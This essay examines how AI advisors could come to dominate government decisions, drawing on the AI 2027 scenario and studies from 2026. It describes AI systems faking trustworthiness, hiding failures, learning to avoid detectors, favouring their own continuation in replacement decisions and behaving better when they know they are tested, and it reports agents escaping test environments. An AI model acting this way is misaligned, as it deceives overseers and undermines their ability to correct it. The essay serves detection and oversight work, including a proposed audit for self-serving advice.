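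A threefold advantage may not be possible. US House members who run for reelection usually win more than 90% of the time. If abstainers kept winning 90% of their races, users who never lost would win only 1.11 times as often. For the advantage to be much larger, challengers with AI advice would have to beat sitting members far more often than challengers do now. Agent-5 might be good enough to make that happen, but a well-advised politician can still lose because of a recession or an unpopular party leader.

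Elections could also work against leaders who use AI advice. If voters disliked AI advice and these leaders kept their seats only 90% as often as those who refused it, their share of seats would fall from 10% to about 6% in five terms.

In *AI 2027*, almost every official with access already uses Agent-5, so competition would only have to remove the few who don't. Elections would do this slowly too. If abstainers made up 10% of Congress and users did 1.5 times as well, one election would cut the abstainers' share to about 7%. Most of the "luddites" and "dinosaurs" would still be in office in 2029, and still abstaining unless they had changed their minds.

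Promotions can happen faster. If a company reviewed its managers every three months and those who used AI advice did 1.5 times as well in each review, they would go from 10% to half of the managers in about 16 months. A president who relied on Agent-5 could take just an afternoon to dismiss a defence secretary who refused to use it. But this only explains how reliance on AI spreads from a leader who already has it to the people below her. Voters choose the president herself only once every four years.

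### Copying a successful rival

Politicians can learn from colleagues who do better without losing their jobs. If each abstainer compared notes with one randomly chosen colleague every month, and had a 10% chance of starting to use AI whenever that colleague used it, the share of users would rise from 10% to half in a little under two years. The ratio of users to abstainers would grow by a factor of about 1.1 each month, whereas in the slowest election example it grew that much each term. With a 50% chance of copying, the share would reach half in five months.

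Imitation is therefore fast enough to fit the timeline of *AI 2027*, provided that people can see the benefits. A senator can tell within a week that her rival's speeches have improved, but it may take her years to find out whether the AI gave him good advice on the budget, and by then she may not know which of his decisions it influenced. She is likely to copy his use of AI first in campaigning and publicity, where success shows quickly.

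A leader can also use an AI without depending on it. The senator could let it write her speeches and still ask her own staff how to vote. She would become dependent only if she dismissed her staff, as the finance minister did with her forecasters.

After a public failure, leaders can stop copying colleagues who rely on AI advisors, or give up their own. If an AI-designed benefits system left thousands of people without money, leaders who had kept their human advisors would look wise. Worryingly, this means that an AI that hid its failures would spread faster than an equally capable one that reported them.

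### Fear of a foreign rival

A frightened government can move even faster because it doesn't need to see results. The Oversight Committee commits the whole American project to Agent-4 in a single 6–4 vote. Its members only need to believe that China won't hold back.

Some American officials now make this argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an AI pause, saying China wouldn't join one. He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter.

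Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. But many of the people building AI seem to want the option of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. The Decoder singles out the statement's key sentence, about the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

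People who would gladly stop if they knew that others had stopped are in what game theorists call an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to punish cheats because everyone is tempted to cheat, but in an assurance game it may be enough for inspectors to show each side that the other has stopped. An assurance game also fits Kokotajlo's account of his wargames, in which most players want a deal but worry that the other side will break it. However, 1,200 employees can't speak for their companies' shareholders, let alone for Bessent or the Chinese government.

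It is hard to say how far the fear of China is justified. Euronews (2026) reports that in July China launched its own organization for AI cooperation, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the US, Britain or the EU. But Chinese officials also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Some of the fear may also serve the interests of American technology companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that they began talking about a race with China to fend off regulation, and cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an example.

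Fear of China, even when justified, is mainly a reason to build powerful AI, and taking the AI's advice is a further step. A president could race to develop better AI for science and defence while relying on human advisors for treaties and taxes. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the generals take that further step because Agent-5 is the best strategist they have and they think they could lose a war without it. That reasoning is strongest for missile defence, where humans may respond too slowly. It is much weaker for a treaty that diplomats will spend six months negotiating, but the American president takes Agent-5's advice on that too.

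### When ignoring advice looks like malpractice

The claim that leaders who refuse AI advice lose out also has a hopeful version. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, the AI researcher Carl Shulman imagines that people can demonstrate which AI models have better judgement than any human and give consistently trustworthy advice. Anyone can see what those models recommend, so a politician who ignored them would be in roughly the position of an executive who fabricates a balance sheet.

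Shulman argues that people give each other more discretion when it is unclear whether someone has done wrong. A newspaper will sack a journalist who invents an interview, because everybody agrees that this is dishonest, but it will probably keep one who reports only the facts that suit her side, because people disagree about where selective reporting begins. Politicians benefit from the same vagueness. A minister who spends too little on pandemic preparation can say afterwards that the experts were divided, but this excuse would fail if everyone knew that the best available advisor had told him to spend more.

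Shulman's main example is COVID-19. Local officials in Wuhan would have asked an AI about the first unexplained illnesses, and it would have told them to alert the national government. Hiding the outbreak after that would have ended their careers. If officials in Washington had asked an AI only how to get Donald Trump re-elected, it would have recommended faster vaccine trials, including trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and identified which officials and regulations were causing delays. Shulman thinks the US should have spent at least ten times as much on its vaccine programme. He says it didn't partly because politicians feared embarrassment if they paid for a vaccine that failed. They could have deflected the blame by citing a trusted AI's advice.

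That protection from blame would also make it harder to overrule a bad advisor. Suppose an AI recommends closing a hospital, and the health minister thinks there is a 60% chance that it is wrong. If she closes the hospital and patients suffer, she can point to the advice, but if she keeps it open and they suffer, she loses her job. She will probably close it. This is a good outcome if the AI is nearly always right when it disagrees with ministers, but if the AI is misaligned, the same incentive deters the people who might have stopped it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on Shulman's assumption that people can first prove the AI trustworthy, and in the race ending Agent-5 fakes much of that proof.

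But Shulman's advisor works in public, while Agent-5 can give each official slightly different advice and nobody compares the answers. Doctors, opposition parties and competing AIs could notice if an AI slanted its published advice about hospitals. In Shulman's example, conservatives who distrust other companies' models ask Grok, built by Elon Musk's company, and get the same facts about vaccines. Public scrutiny seems to be a fairly strong safeguard for health policy, but it would do little for military plans, which governments have to keep secret.

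Shulman also describes a case where people who refuse an AI lose out even though its influence is harmful. Suppose Iran's ruling clerics noticed that some AIs weakened their users' faith and others strengthened it. They might require everyone, including themselves, to use the second kind. Officials would then compete to show their loyalty, and an official who refused the approved AI would look suspicious. The regime could drive its own leaders into delusion this way. Officials who use the AI can replace those who refuse it because the people in charge reward use, whether or not the advice helps anyone govern better.

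### Would people let it happen?

So far the argument has treated the public mostly as voters who reward good results. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this makes the public far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms from AI piling up until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows things down.

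Jedlička draws on sociology to explain what might slow the adoption of AI. People act on what they expect a technology to do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If they expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom, they can organize before it does. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were. He imagines one political bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and another of people who have lost work or independence because of it.

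He also expects countries to take different approaches to AI. The EU has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the US, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI whenever it wants. Early decisions can also last a very long time, as when the British parliament settled a fight between railway companies over the width of their tracks in 1846. Similarly, a country that decided early that human officials must draft its laws might still have such officials decades later, when a minister needed somebody to check an AI's work.

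Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before any such AI exists, so a widely believed prediction of an AI takeover might help prevent the takeover.

He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before any revolt. He offers reasons to expect more than one possible future, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

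Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but they expect AI-run surveillance and policing to make it much harder. That argument applies only once the state has automated its police, and most of the resistance Jedlička has in mind would come earlier.

A more serious difficulty is that advice is hard to protest against because it is given in private. Weavers could see the looms and screenwriters can read their contracts, but nobody outside the ministry knows who drew up the energy minister's list of five sites. A politician could speak at a rally against AI after privately using AI to improve the speech. Public anger seems more likely to keep AI out of classrooms and police stations than out of a president's private office.

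*AI 2027* also depicts public opposition. OpenBrain's net approval rating falls towards minus 40%, and people march against AI because they fear for their jobs. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Congress and the courts still fail to stop the company because they are too slow, too poorly informed, and either too divided or too willing to defer to the President. Jedlička himself thinks this scenario, with its rival powers and domestic conflict, may be closer to reality than the gradual ones.

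### Slow institutions

Governments might also fail to adopt AI because they are slow. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the best recent case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that new AI abilities can appear quickly while organizations take decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them.

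If they are right, leaders who refuse AI advice have less to fear, because they can't lose to AI-advised rivals until their rivals start using AI. Caution can also be an advantage. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding its robotaxis, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding.

Some organizations have moved much faster than the factories did. By June 2026, Anthropic's AI was writing more than 80% of the company's own code, Axios reports. This is relevant to *AI 2027*, where dependence begins inside an AI company. In that scenario, leaders can get into trouble before the whole economy adopts AI, once a few hundred powerful people start asking an AI for advice. A president can do that without the building redesign that factories needed.

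Giving an AI authority takes much longer than asking it questions. Before an AI can command missiles, somebody has to connect it to the weapons, test it, change the rules of engagement and persuade officers to accept the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect people to be reluctant at first to let AIs buy things without approval, and to take a few years to get used to small automatic purchases. Yet the generals in their scenario hand over much of the military within about a year of first encountering Agent-5. Fear of China might explain some of the difference, but this is one of the places where the scenario's timeline looks too short.

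Gradual disempowerment can still happen after a delay of twenty years, because it doesn't depend on AI being adopted by a particular date. Slow institutions might even make it more likely, since a parliament that takes ten years to adopt AI may take just as long to notice what its ministries have lost.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenBrain keeps working in the race ending because it thinks it would lose too much by stopping. In 2026, a real company in a similar position stopped at least part of its work more than once. OpenAI revealed in July that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks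 on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and admitted that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training by late October. It expects to "hit pause" again as other problems come up, Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

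These pauses and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, make the committee's decision in the scenario look less inevitable. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground. It released its GPT-6 Astra model about two weeks after announcing the August measures, and days later revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' most famous open problems. It also now monitors its models much more heavily than OpenBrain does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, while OpenBrain uses 1% of all its computing power for monitoring. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the gap is large.

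Pausing can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

But OpenAI was responding to incidents that outsiders could see. Agent-4's critics have only ambiguous test results, and Agent-5 takes care never to cause an incident. The real pauses also lasted weeks and covered only part of the company's work. More importantly, a company can pause training without depending on AI any less. In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it expected its models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models", which is much the same job that OpenBrain gives Agent-4.

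Anthropic's record fits the competition argument better. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web later reported. In June it became the first leading AI company to call for a coordinated global way to pause, and in August it said its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to stop. Fear of losing ground by pausing alone would explain this behavior, but so would sincere trust in its safeguards. OpenAI has also left itself room to follow its rivals. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes an earlier version of OpenAI's safety rules that let the company adjust its standards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

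Shulman opposes voluntary pauses that come too early, for a related reason. If only the most worried companies stop, the least worried gain influence. He also thinks willingness to pause is worth more later, when AI is automating its own development and having six months instead of two could decide whether people keep control. He would prefer an international agreement covering that period or, failing that, a leading company far enough ahead to slow down safely. His worst case is a close race between companies, which is roughly what the summer of 2026 looked like.

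The US government has sent mixed signals. In September, Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which goes further than the President does in the race ending. Days later, he told reporters that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

Polls generally find that more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly, which suggests that a candidate could win votes by promising to slow it down. These polls are weaker evidence that voters would punish a president for taking an AI's advice, because people can dislike the speed of AI development without minding who uses it. A candidate could also promise to govern without AI, but voters would have no way of knowing whether she consulted it in private.

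## What warning signs do the scenarios predict?

A president who consults an AI in private leaves traces inside her government. Her office logs how long she spends with it, her staff know how often she overrules it, and somebody wrote the software that monitors it. Many such traces appear in the takeover scenarios, mostly as passing details of life shortly before people lose control.

Some of these details look sinister but reveal little about whether an advisor is loyal. A warning sign is useful only if a disloyal advisor is more likely to show it than a loyal one. A long record of good answers also reveals little, because either kind of advisor could produce one.

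| Area | Sign | Where it appears | How to measure it | Would an honest, useful AI produce it too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's conduct | Leaders talk to the AI for hours every day | Race ending | Usage logs | Yes |
| | Losing access would distress them | Race ending | Switch it off for a day and count the decisions they postpone | Yes |
| | They almost never refuse its recommendations | Race ending; British and European "take-off" scenarios | Share refused, including some with planted errors | Yes, if its advice is good |
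| Advice | The AI plays down arguments against its own interests | Race ending | Change only who benefits, then compare the answers | Seldom |
| | It brokers favours between officials | Race ending | Log each deal it suggests and who gains | Yes, but the AI itself should rarely gain |
| | It offers only weak counterarguments | Rushing's politician | Compare them with an independent expert's | Sometimes, through flattery or carelessness |
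| Oversight | It designed much of its own monitoring | Race ending | Record who wrote each part | Yes |
| | AIs wrote the safety case | Both endings | Count the claims people have checked without AI | Yes |
| | Alarms stop after a quick fix | Race ending | Keep some alarms out of the retraining and run them afterwards | Yes, if the alarms were false |
| | Experts rely on one AI to interpret evidence about another | Rival-AIs scenario | Have a second team interpret it without that AI | Yes |
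| Public debate | People mock critics for earlier false alarms | Race ending | Compare the critics' old predictions with their new ones | Yes |
| | People call non-users backward | Race ending | Survey officials | Yes |
| Gradual scenarios | Nobody replaces departing experts | Gradual disempowerment | Vacancies, and the months needed to rebuild a team | Yes |
| | No one can explain a decision without the AI | Gradual disempowerment | Ask officials to explain it with the AI switched off | Yes |

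### Signs that an honest AI would also produce

Most of the answers in the last column are yes. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the Americans have an honest advisor and still show many of the same signs. OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3. Its 400,000 copies write reports in advance on the hundred questions they think users are most likely to ask, which looks a lot like setting the agenda. When Safer-4 arrives, the technical staff sit at their screens while AIs tutor them, and they still fall further behind. An inspector who visited both versions of OpenBrain and recorded only how much people relied on AI would struggle to tell which one was in danger.

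Public debate could mislead someone looking for warning signs. If an AI is honest, the people who predicted that it would betray everyone are wrong, and others have more reason to mock them. It would be more useful to check whether today's critics are repeating a failed prediction or making a different one.

Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. A minister who accepts 98% of her advisor's recommendations may have a superb advisor, or she may have stopped reading them. Auditors could find out by adding 20 faulty recommendations to 400 real ones, and making sure none of the faulty ones take effect if she approves them. If she catches 15, her high acceptance rate probably reflects good advice. If she catches one, she is approving almost anything she is sent. This test measures how well the minister checks recommendations, not whether her advisor is loyal.

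Measuring dependence is still useful because it shows how much a government would lose if its AI advisor turned out to be disloyal. It matters even more in the gradual scenarios, where the AI may be honest throughout and the loss of human expertise is itself the harm. For example, a finance ministry might need three years to rebuild its forecasting team.

When alarms stop after a quick fix, it is unclear whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid detection. In the rival-AIs scenario from the AI Futures Project, a model built by the company NeuroMorph appears to cheat less often on its tasks, but the company's safety team finds that this is largely because the cheating has become harder to catch. A developer with ten detectors could reduce the ambiguity by using five of them while retraining a model and keeping the other five aside. If the first five stopped going off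 and the others did not, the model would probably have learned which alarms to avoid.

A company's choice of experts can also be a warning sign. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that AI safety has no agreed standards, so it has long been easy to find an expert who will call almost any method safe. A regulator could ask DeepCent how many experts it consulted before finding one who approved.

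### Does the advice change when the AI has something to gain?

Advice slanted in the AI's favour is the sign in the table that best distinguishes a dishonest advisor from an honest one. An honest advisor may be flattering, overenthusiastic or wrong, but it has little reason to change its recommendation because one outcome would give it more computing power.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models for something similar. Each model was given a thousand invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. It judged every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times. A consistent model would give the same answer in both roles. Thirteen of the 23 changed their answer to favour themselves in more than 40%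 of cases. As the system in use, they tended to warn of switching costs that nobody had mentioned, and as the replacement they dismissed those costs as negligible.

The models also judged the cases as neutral outsiders. They usually gave the same answers when cast as the replacement, but the most biased models often answered differently when cast as the system in use. The bias was strongest when the new system was better by less than two percentage points. In those cases a reasonable person could have argued either way, so a minister would be least likely to notice the bias.

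A low reversal rate doesn't prove good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in only 3.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any model. But when Migliarini and colleagues repeated the exercise with real systems and real scores, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some that scored worse. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the reversals may also be role-play, since a model told that it is the system in use may argue as it thinks such a system would, but a president would still want to know about them.

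An advisor can also push opinions that have nothing to do with its own survival. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no correct answer, on subjects from student debt to office etiquette. The researchers first made each model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, a simulated user leaned one way or the other and asked for help thinking it through. Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score meant the reply favoured the model's own side.

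Suppose a reply scores +3 when the user agrees with the model and +1 when the user disagrees. The average, 2, measures how much the model's own view shapes its advice. Half the difference, 1, measures how much the advice follows the user. These two numbers roughly distinguish the transport minister who gets advice that follows her aims from the one who gets the coastal route whatever she asks for.

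The six models differed widely on public policy. Three mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to press its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse was withholding views that Sonnet mostly didn't have. Across all subjects, 85% of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position didn't mention that the model had a view of its own.

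All six models could argue strongly for either side when asked, with almost no trace of their own opinion. A government that tested an advisor only by asking for the best case on each side would therefore miss the bias. But Pradhan and colleagues used a single English prompt template for each kind of request, so it isn't clear how well their results apply to long conversations. An advisor having an opinion about student debt is also much less worrying than an advisor having a stake in the answer it gives.

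### A test that a ministry could run

The same method could show whether an advisor favours itself, but a test would have to allow for the fact that many models seem to favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly ranked AI options first. An advisor that recommends building a data centre may only be showing this general bias, picked up in training, rather than favouring itself.

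Suppose the energy ministry's auditors collect 200 choices between two options of roughly equal merit, such as two routes for a power line. They write two versions of each choice that differ in one fact. In one, the northern route would supply a data centre that runs the ministry's own advisor, and in the other it would supply an identical data centre that runs a competitor's AI. An advisor that favours data centres in general should treat both versions alike. The auditors give each version to a fresh copy of the advisor that has no memory of the other versions and can't contact the other copies.

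Some answers will change for no good reason. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, ran small tests of this kind for *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* One model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss economics institute. The rating fell to 0.58 when the same words were attributed to a foundation that normally opposes nuclear power, because the model treated that attribution as implausible. Many people would take the argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent.

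The auditors should therefore count which way the answers change. Suppose the advisor makes the same recommendation in 170 of the 200 pairs, switches towards the route that helps itself in 25, and switches away from it in 5. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the chance that 25 or more of the 30 would favour the advisor would be about 1 in 6,000.

That advisor slants its advice in about 10% of cases. An advisor that did so in only 2% of cases might produce 9 switches in its own favour and 5 against, and a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in five. With 2,000 pairs, the same advisor would produce about 90 and 50, and a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries. Human advisors would never answer 2,000 pairs of questions, but copies of an AI could do it in an afternoon.

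The auditors have to guess what the advisor might want. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. So besides data centres, the cases could involve the budget for monitoring the advisor, a proposal to replace it, or a rule that people must review its work. The auditors could look for a secret loyalty by varying whether the head of the AI company benefits.

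If an advisor fails this test, the ministry has strong evidence that something is wrong, though not necessarily that the advisor is plotting. An honest advisor might believe that it deserves the data centre more than a competitor whose honesty it doubts. The minister should still discount its advice about who gets the data centre.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the advisor may recognize that it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was in an evaluation, its reversals fell from about 33% to 20%, although its results varied a lot between runs. Auditors could make the test harder to recognize by using decisions that the ministry hasn't yet made. They should also keep the cases from the developer, because Migliarini and colleagues warn that training a model to score well would hide the fault without fixing it. Agent-5 would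 probably pass anyway, but a less careful system might not.

### What officials were doing in late 2026

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the AI his unsorted ideas, asks it to organize them and add two or three more, thinks about the result, and usually repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official role, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. Both accounts may be true if he counts this as private use, but his thoughts about digital policy presumably carry over into his official work.

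British officials have been only slightly more open. *New Scientist* obtained seven of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT prompts when he was technology secretary, including one asking why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The government then rejected requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch also asked a model to draft replies to emails from the offices of two German politicians, each requesting an evidence-based view of AI regulation. The model wrote to the Social Democrat's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, that it favoured caution. It gave its confidence as medium both times. Each email hinted at the answer its sender hoped for, though similar changes in other tests sometimes made no difference. This looks like flattery rather than self-interest. But the two parties govern Germany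 together, so ministers from each could arrive at the same meeting with opposite accounts of the evidence from the same AI.

The US military has adopted AI on a much larger scale. Its platform, GenAI.mil, started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and 80,000 users (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). Grok, which Hegseth had announced in January, did not arrive until 31 August, together with ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). About 3 million military and civilian workers now have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). In September, more than 2 million people used the platform in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

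These numbers show little more than that AI has become an ordinary office tool at the Pentagon, because they count a clerk who shortens an email the same as a general who asks whether to move a fleet. One top US Army general has said that "Chat and I" have become "really close lately", which Rushing cites as a sign of how quickly officials are adopting AI. But we can't tell from this one remark what the general asks or how often he disagrees with the answer.

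Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Congress relies on such reports to supervise the Pentagon. If a senator's staff summarized a report with the same model that wrote it, that model would also select which parts the senator saw.

### Who is keeping count?

Several researchers have proposed ways to track loss of control over AI, but few of these concern leaders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes seven indicators, including scheming, deception and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. All seven describe what an AI does, so a government could monitor them all and still miss that a minister had stopped reading documents before signing them.

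*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also examines how people behave, using a large set of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users treated the AI as an authority, and some apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, though the researchers couldn't say why. The users were members of the public, and officials may behave differently.

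The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to gather figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and the state, so that people can follow gradual disempowerment as it happens. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests similar long-term tracking for military AI, because people may lose control in steps too small to notice until they have already given up their authority.

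The most precise proposal is in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which defines an index for a person who takes an AI's advice:

Disempowerment = what she could have achieved without the AI − what she can expect to achieve with it

The finance minister's original aims determine both values, so an advisor can't improve its score by changing what she wants. Suppose she could have achieved 60 points' worth of her aims alone, and achieves 75 by following her AI. The index is −15, which means the AI has helped her. But if her forecasters have left by the fifth year, she might achieve only 30 points if she ignored the AI. The index would still be −15, so a government should also track what she would achieve if she ignored the AI, which has fallen by half. Under the paper's assumptions, what a person can achieve without relying on the AI's messages declines as its influence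 grows, even if her goals stay the same.

Neither figure is easy to obtain. A ministry can only find out what it would achieve without an AI by keeping some people working without one.

No government appears to publish how often its senior officials refuse an AI's recommendations, or how long a department would take to rebuild the expertise it has lost. There also seems to be no public record of the deals that AIs suggest to politicians and who gains from them. Researchers have tested whether models favour themselves in invented cases, but apparently not whether an AI advisor working in government does so in the decisions it is asked about. Some agencies may collect such figures in secret. Time spent with the AI is the easiest figure to collect, since providers already have the logs, but Wildberger's ministry has no official use to report.

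AlgorithmWatch found that governments often require "human oversight" without specifying what the human should do, so an official who skims an answer and approves it may satisfy the rule. It also points out that reviewing conversations one at a time misses some problems. Somebody would have to compare officials' conversations to discover that they had all received the same slanted answer.

### Why the signs change nothing in the race ending

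OpenBrain's researchers do see warning signs. In one experiment, they deliberately build misaligned models and find that training wouldn't reliably remove the fault and that the company wouldn't be able to tell whether it remained. This should have made the committee distrust a later absence of warning signs. But it doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned, so the researchers' opponents can accept the finding and still call the case unproven. The opponents also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 can't do much harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching it.

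The committee has not agreed in advance how much evidence would make it stop. It has to weigh an uncertain danger against the visible harm of stopping. Suppose its members rate the harm from a misaligned AI at 100 and the harm from stopping at 20. They should stop if they think the chance of misalignment is above 20%. A few months later, the AI also advises the Cabinet and helps run the military, and the harm from stopping might be 60. If they rate the harm from misalignment as before, the same members would now want to be 60% sure. Their growing dependence on the AI is a warning sign, but it leads them to demand more evidence before stopping.

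In AI 2027, Agent-5 makes sure that no alarming evidence reaches the committee. Most of the signs that remain would also appear if Agent-5 were honest, so someone could reasonably argue that officials love it because it is good at its job.

The critics in *AI 2027* notice that Agent-5 seems to play down the case for actions that would harm its interests. This is the one sign that could have settled the argument, but other people dismiss it as circumstantial, and nobody runs a paired test. At first, most of the people who suspect Agent-5 have no access to it, and the officials who could question it see no reason to. By the time the public can use it, the officials who would have to act on a bad result are taking advice from Agent-5.
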